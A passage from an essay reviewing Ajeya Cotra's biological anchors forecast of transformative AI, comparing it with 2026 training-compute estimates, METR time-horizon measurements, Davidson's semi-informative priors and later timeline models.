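A model can write tests for its own program, run them, and keep fixing whatever fails. Developers can use similar tests as rewards in training. Both give quick feedback on a long project, and Cotra had expected this kind of shortcut to shorten horizons. Choosing a research direction has no such shortcut, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

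METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

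Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found an even larger gap in figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam estimated from the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available in September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out to about 12 minutes. Naam's long horizons are extrapolations, so some of the gap may come from the method. Redwood Research had estimated that METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies differ by only a factor of two or three.

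These failures are the best evidence that a transformative model might need long training horizons, but they have other explanations. Real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, context that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. A model without this context may fail however its developers trained it. Redwood Research also suggests that, outside the fields where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, judgement improves mostly through pretraining, which progresses two or three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, better judgement will require more computation but not longer waits for feedback, and the short-horizon anchor could still be right.

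### Cotra's view in 2026

Cotra now works at METR, and her recent forecasts use its measure, the 50% time horizon. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By March she thought this was much too low. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

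GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of about 40 hours in November, at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. METR had added more open-ended tasks by then, so the comparison isn't exact.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour and is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always has parts that different people can do. She described most large software projects as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat." In the extreme case, models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size, with some managing the others.

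She thought this probably would not work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. Alexander makes a similar argument using the example of AI researchers, who may stay at one laboratory for less than a year on average but still contribute to longer projects.

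This argument is about finished models, but if a long project is a series of shorter tasks, developers can also train a model on those tasks, with feedback after each one. Most work would then not require the million-second horizons, about 12 days of continuous experience, at which the long-horizon anchor begins. Cotra's example of a possible exception is a mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture.

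None of these forecasts gives a date for TAI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in early 2026, Alexander cited Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 and could only guess that she had since moved it earlier.

### Today's training runs on the anchor scale

The anchors are measured in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, so comparing a current training run with them requires estimating the run's physical computation and then adjusting for better algorithms. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020. If physical computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest run of 2026 took about 6.5e26 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, each FLOP in 2026 is worth about 730 FLOP in 2020, so the run's effective compute was about 5e29 FLOP. Starting instead from Epoch AI's simulated median of 8e25 FLOP for the largest run of 2025 gives about 2e29 FLOP.

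The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain part of this estimate, because Ho and colleagues could measure it only roughly. If the computation needed halved every 14 months instead of every eight, algorithms would have improved about 35-fold since 2020. Effective compute would then be about 2e28 FLOP, which is about twice the lifetime anchor's median rather than 50 times as large.

The largest training run used 5e29 FLOP, as a best guess, which is far more than the 1e24 FLOP of a human childhood, and it did not produce TAI. Cotra was therefore right to raise the lifetime anchor. In the simplified model from earlier, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, leaving the anchor's median at 1e24 would put about 97% of its probability below the largest training run. Her median of 1e28 puts 71% below it.

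For each anchor, the table removes the probability below 5e29 FLOP and rescales the rest to add up to 100%.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Share of the anchor below 5e29 FLOP | Weight after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 71% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Genome | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 6% | 32% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 0% | 11% |
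| None of these | 10% | 0% | 11% |

Only the lifetime anchor loses much of its weight. Together, the anchors gave about an 11% chance that TAI would need 5e29 FLOP or less, so the absence of TAI so far is hardly surprising. Ruling out those requirements raises the median only from 1e35 to about 4e35 FLOP. Even this change is probably too large, because Cotra assumed that researchers might take a few years to train a transformative model after they could afford the computation, and the largest runs are recent.

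The "GPT-N" anchor that Cotra added in 2022 can be tested sooner. It is based on a brain-sized language model that would take about 1e30 FLOP to train, only twice the estimate for 2026. The model would count as transformative if it automated most AI research, which Cotra expected to speed up the field about tenfold. According to Newsroom America, a METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

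The abilities of current models are evidence in the other direction. Kokotajlo's argument for giving less weight to the most demanding anchors is much stronger now that models with about 5e29 FLOP of effective compute can do a week of software work. If the evolution anchor's median were right, these models would still have 11 orders of magnitude too little effective compute for transformative AI.

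How far this should move a forecast depends on how strongly today's abilities suggest a low requirement, a judgement that the table doesn't involve. After the adjustment for TAI's absence, the mixture gives a 44% chance that the requirement is below 1e35 FLOP. A forecaster who thinks today's abilities are four times as likely if the requirement is below that level as if it is above should raise the figure to 76%. One who thinks that software work reveals little about the rest of the economy might leave it at 44%. Measurements of existing models don't determine this factor, which affects the answer far more than TAI's absence does.

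## What a simpler forecast would have said

A back-of-the-envelope calculation gets close to Cotra's median without her detailed anchors, weights and horizon lengths. Christiano described the idea while defending her report against Luu. He pointed out that a wide range of horizon lengths gives about the same range of compute requirements as going from a human lifetime to all of evolution. Either way, a rough estimate from the range is "around 5% probability per OOM of compute", where OOM stands for order of magnitude.

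### Five percent per order of magnitude

The neural-network anchors cover about as wide a range of compute as the span between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Horizons of one to a billion subjective seconds give neural-network requirements from about 1e30 to 1e39 FLOP. The brain's computing power could also be 100 times lower or higher than Carlsmith's central value, which moves the requirement by 3.6 orders of magnitude in either direction. This widens the range to about 3e26 to 5e42 FLOP, or 16 orders of magnitude. The lifetime and evolution anchors, at 1e24 and 1e41 FLOP, are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If a forecaster keeps Cotra's 10% for "none of these" and spreads the other 90% evenly over either range, each order of magnitude gets between 5% and 6%. At 0.4 orders of magnitude of progress a year, the chance of TAI rises by about two percentage points a year.

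If the range runs from 10^*a* to 10^*b* FLOP, the median requirement is 10 to the power

*a* + (5/9)(*b* − *a*)

because 50% is five-ninths of 90%. From 1e24 to 1e41, this gives about 3e33 FLOP. Starting instead at 1e28, the median Cotra used for the lifetime anchor, gives about 2e35. Her own median requirement lies between the two, at 3e34 if the anchors don't overlap and about 1e35 if they do.

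The table converts the even spreads into dates using Cotra's price and budget trends, and the rate and limit of algorithmic progress she chose for the medium-horizon anchor. The last column repeats the results of the simplified model of her full mixture.

| | Even spread from 1e24 | Even spread from 1e28 | Cotra's anchors and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median requirement (FLOP) | 3e33 | 2e35 | 1e35 |
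| Chance by 2030 | 29% | 10% | 9% |
| Chance by 2036 | 42% | 28% | 22% |
| Median year | 2039 | 2049 | 2048 |
| Chance by 2100 | 76% | 72% | 77% |

The spread that starts at 1e28 comes close to the full model in every row. It would also have put 12% of the probability below 5e29 FLOP, the estimated effective compute of the largest 2026 training runs, compared with 11% for the anchors.

The start of the range matters much more. Starting at 1e24 FLOP triples the chance by 2030 and moves the median ten years earlier, although the median would move by less than two years at the growth rates of the early 2020s. Cotra's discount for models so cheap that somebody would already have trained one closes a little of the gap, and a forecast doesn't need six anchors to use it. The discount applied to costs between $1 million and $30 billion, or 1e23 to 3e27 FLOP at 2020 prices. If it shrinks steadily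 over that range, an even spread from 1e24 has a median of about 1e34 FLOP, which somebody could afford in about 2041.

The detailed anchors made the forecast less sensitive to its upper limit. Raising the top of the even spread from 1e41 to 1e45, the ceiling that the energy calculations support, moves its median from 2049 to about 2066, but the same change to the evolution anchor delays Cotra's median by only a few months. She had put 75% of her weight on anchors between the extremes, so the evolution anchor's assumption about how many worms had ever lived had little effect on her median.

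People disagree about whether ignorance justifies an even spread. In an online argument about evolution as a ceiling, one participant defended it as a rule of thumb for any unknown number between two distant limits. If 1e43 FLOP is enough for some task and 1e23 isn't, there is at first sight a 50% chance that 1e33 is enough. The participant admitted that the rule fails for vastly larger ranges. A critic replied that the ceiling comes from brute-force evolution, which is useless with the amounts of computation available to people. Neural networks are a different method and might stop improving at any size, regardless of evolution's ceiling. This objection favours Cotra's neural-network anchors over an even spread, because they at least estimate the computation needed for a method that researchers use.

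Christiano thought the most plausible criticism of the broad distribution was that people might be able to tell from existing AI systems that they were not far from transformative. The next most plausible criticism, especially of a 20% or higher chance of transformative AI in the near term, was that people could tell from those systems that they probably weren't close.

### Counting failures since 1956

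Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, started from much less information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is a more demanding target than TAI.

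The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never happened, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule implies that in 1956 people should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes, a 91% chance within ten years.

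Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a smaller number. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*X*, the chance of success within *m* further years after *n* failures is

*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

He favoured an *X* of about 300, after considering how often serious research fields achieve their central aims and how often transformative technologies appear. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the probability is 16/379, or 4%. It is 9% with an *X* of 100 and 1.5% with an *X* of 1,000. The failures make little difference to someone who expected AGI to be hard from the start, so a very low estimate has to come from the choice of *X*.

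He then counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial, instead of each year. Computation was growing fast, so many more trials would take place by 2036, and the estimate rose to 11%.

The full text that Open Philanthropy published also contains a forecast that spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between 1e21 and 1e41 FLOP, or 4% for each, and leaves 20% for larger requirements. The lower limit is the computation needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks. Davidson assumed developers would need at least that much to test and debug it. If the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, it will use 3.3 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3. That gives a probability of about 13%, or 15% after removing the possibilities that GPT-3 had already ruled out. With a budget of $100 billion, the probability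 is 29%, and the average of the 15% and 29% figures is 22%.

Together with Cotra's forecast, these estimates show roughly what each ingredient contributes.

| Forecast | New ingredient | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| One trial per year | Length of the effort so far | 4% |
| One trial per 1% increase in computation | Growth of training runs | 11% |
| Even spread from 1e21 to 1e41 FLOP | Limits on the requirement | 22% |
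| Cotra's model | Six anchors and their weights | about 20% |

Adding growth in computation more than doubles the estimate, and adding the limits doubles it again. Adding the anchors and weights hardly changes it. The last two rows match closely partly by luck, because Davidson was forecasting AGI and left out gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would have raised his figure. But even a ten-point difference between those rows would be smaller than the combined effect of the first two additions.

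Davidson also tried single biological anchors in his own framework. One version assumed a 50% chance that a lifetime's computation would be enough for AGI, and the other a 50% chance that evolution's would be. The lifetime version gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and the evolution version gave about 17%, although evolution's computation is 17 orders of magnitude larger. The lifetime result was lower because that version implied AGI by about 2020, so the failure to build it counted heavily against that version. The evolution version counted failures only from 1e21 FLOP onward, so it included few of them.

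Davidson's overall estimate gave equal initial weight to trials measured in years, researchers' working time and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He wrote that he set such weights "using intuition". The estimated probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered the 2036 figure to 4.6%. Epoch AI reads the forecast as giving about 11% by 2050 and a median arrival date after 2100.

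Cotra's model gives 78% by 2100, and the result differs from Davidson's mainly because Davidson's framework sets no upper limit on the compute AGI might need. Under that framework, each failure makes AGI look harder and lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds. If the probability is instead spread evenly up to a limit, each failure rules out part of the range and raises the chance that the next order of magnitude is enough. Davidson thought the even spread was more suitable for anyone who considers AGI very likely by the time training runs match evolution's compute. Cotra's high probability for this century therefore depends on the bounding argument, and the anchors between the bounds contribute little to it.

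### Agreement near 2050

Other people had reached similar dates without the anchors. *Biological Anchors* reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines users' predictions, had a median of 2052, the same as Cotra's unrounded figure. In an earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 352 AI experts gave a median of 2062 for AI that could outperform humans at all tasks. Four of Cotra's six anchors also gave dates within 20 years of 2050.

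Alexander offered an optimistic and a pessimistic explanation for why the forecasts agree. Good methods may converge on the truth, as hundreds of different proofs of the Pythagorean theorem do, or everyone may have adjusted their numbers towards a date that felt reasonable, in line with Platt's law.

The anchors' agreement only weakly supports the optimist. The four anchors' medians run from 1e28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor to 3e34 for the medium-horizon anchor, a span of 6.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's trends cover that span in about 16 years, so a large difference in computation becomes a modest difference in dates. Metaculus users could have read her report, so the expert survey, which came before it, is better evidence. But the survey's results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question.

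The agreement also looks less impressive when more forecasts are included. Davidson's median was after 2100, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviewed the literature and found that forecasts spanned "a broad spectrum of timelines". The dates near 2050 came mostly from people who followed AI closely, who may have known more than the others or picked up the same expectations.

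By 2026 all three medians looked too late. Forecasts with independent errors would be less likely to miss in the same direction, so the shared miss somewhat favours the pessimist. But forecasters can make the same error without copying one another's dates. For example, hardly anyone in 2020 expected effective compute to grow tenfold a year.

The agreement made the report almost irrelevant to Alexander's own view. He averaged the forecasts from Metaculus, the survey and Cotra and got roughly what he already believed. He considered the report "insufficiently different" to worry about how far to update.

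### Model and intuition

Cotra wrote in 2022 that when she finished the model, its outputs were "roughly close to my all-things-considered probabilities" because other ways of thinking about timelines gave her little reason to move away from them. She added that her probabilities had varied a lot, and that she would have given noticeably different numbers on another day or with another framing.

Cotra may have come to believe the model's output, or she may have adjusted the model until it matched what she already believed. Either would explain why her view is close to the final output. Her loss of confidence in long horizons suggests that the work did change her mind about some inputs. But she chose the weights by judgement while she could see the resulting curve, and those weights removed most of the probability of very early TAI. Knowing what she believed before she started work in May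 2019 would help show which explanation is right.

In 2022, she acknowledged pressures on her estimates. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to change it slowly. But most people around her expected TAI soon, and over two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She was also less curious than she thought she should be about objections from economists and others who expected AI to take longer.

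In a later argument with Yudkowsky about the same question, Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo didn't think his intuition had come first. He remembered the spreadsheet changing his intuitions, although he found it hard to tell which had influenced the other. He agreed that people generally fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuitions still played a central part in his own modelling.

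His account is plausible. Someone can have an opinion about what a trillion times more computation would make possible without realizing which year it implies, and the spreadsheet can be used to work out that year. But the date is no better supported than the opinion behind it, and Yudkowsky was right that the same spreadsheet gives very different dates to people with different opinions.

### What later forecasters kept

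Davidson's 2023 model kept the most from Cotra's. It used her training requirement and added the effects of growing research investment and of automation. In the model, automation sped up hardware and software research as AI went from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the model's median as 2043, nine years before Cotra's.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation would affect the economy, also used Cotra's numbers. Its central requirement for AGI is 1e36.5 (about 3e36) FLOP, with a range of 1e33 to 1e41. *GATE* describes this figure as a rough central estimate from her 2020 report, but it is 1.5 orders of magnitude above the median of her mixture, and the range excludes the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. On her 2020 trends, the higher requirement would delay the forecast date by about a decade.

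Other forecasters kept the idea of a compute requirement and looked for a better way to estimate it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls Cotra's framework the most mechanistically rigorous in the field and contrasts it with Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023. They bounded the requirement using measured relations between a network's training compute and its performance, without any biological quantity.

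Kokotajlo replaced the anchors with his own estimate. Someone recalled him saying in a 2022 talk that he stood on Cotra's shoulders, and he confirmed that he saw his work that way. Another participant found this odd because his later models did not seem to build on hers. The LessWrong essay of February 2026 went further, arguing that he had thrown out the biological anchors and that estimating the computation needed for AGI is the hard part. Both views can be true, because he kept her method for turning a computation requirement into a date but rejected her estimate of the requirement.

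His group's later work makes the division clearer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The first, the "Automated Coder", is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model still sets an amount of effective compute for this milestone, but derives it from METR's task time horizons. It does this by estimating how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need and how much more effective compute it takes to get there.

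This requirement starts from the measured abilities of existing systems, which is close to what Christiano meant by looking at how good they are, but it still depends on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, a threefold reduction brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of this reduction and partly because he now expected horizons to double faster.

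By August, Lifland and colleagues considered the method weak because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and because people disagreed strongly about whether horizons would grow ever faster as effective compute increased. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One, which they preferred, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates revenue.

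In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

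These forecasters therefore all kept Cotra's comparison between a requirement and the growth of effective compute. Davidson and Epoch AI also kept her anchors, at least as a source for the requirement. The AI Futures group did not need the anchors once existing systems were capable enough to measure. Measuring existing systems was hardly an option in 2020, because GPT-3 could do too little useful work for anyone to extrapolate from its effect on researchers' output.

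Simplification has also worked on the forecast's successors. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaced the AI Futures model with a much smaller one and found its conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". Most of the remaining inputs had modest effects on the date. Two uncertainties were still large. One was how to measure algorithmic progress, which was also the input Cotra had trusted least. The other was how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate, which Cotra had tried to work out from biology.
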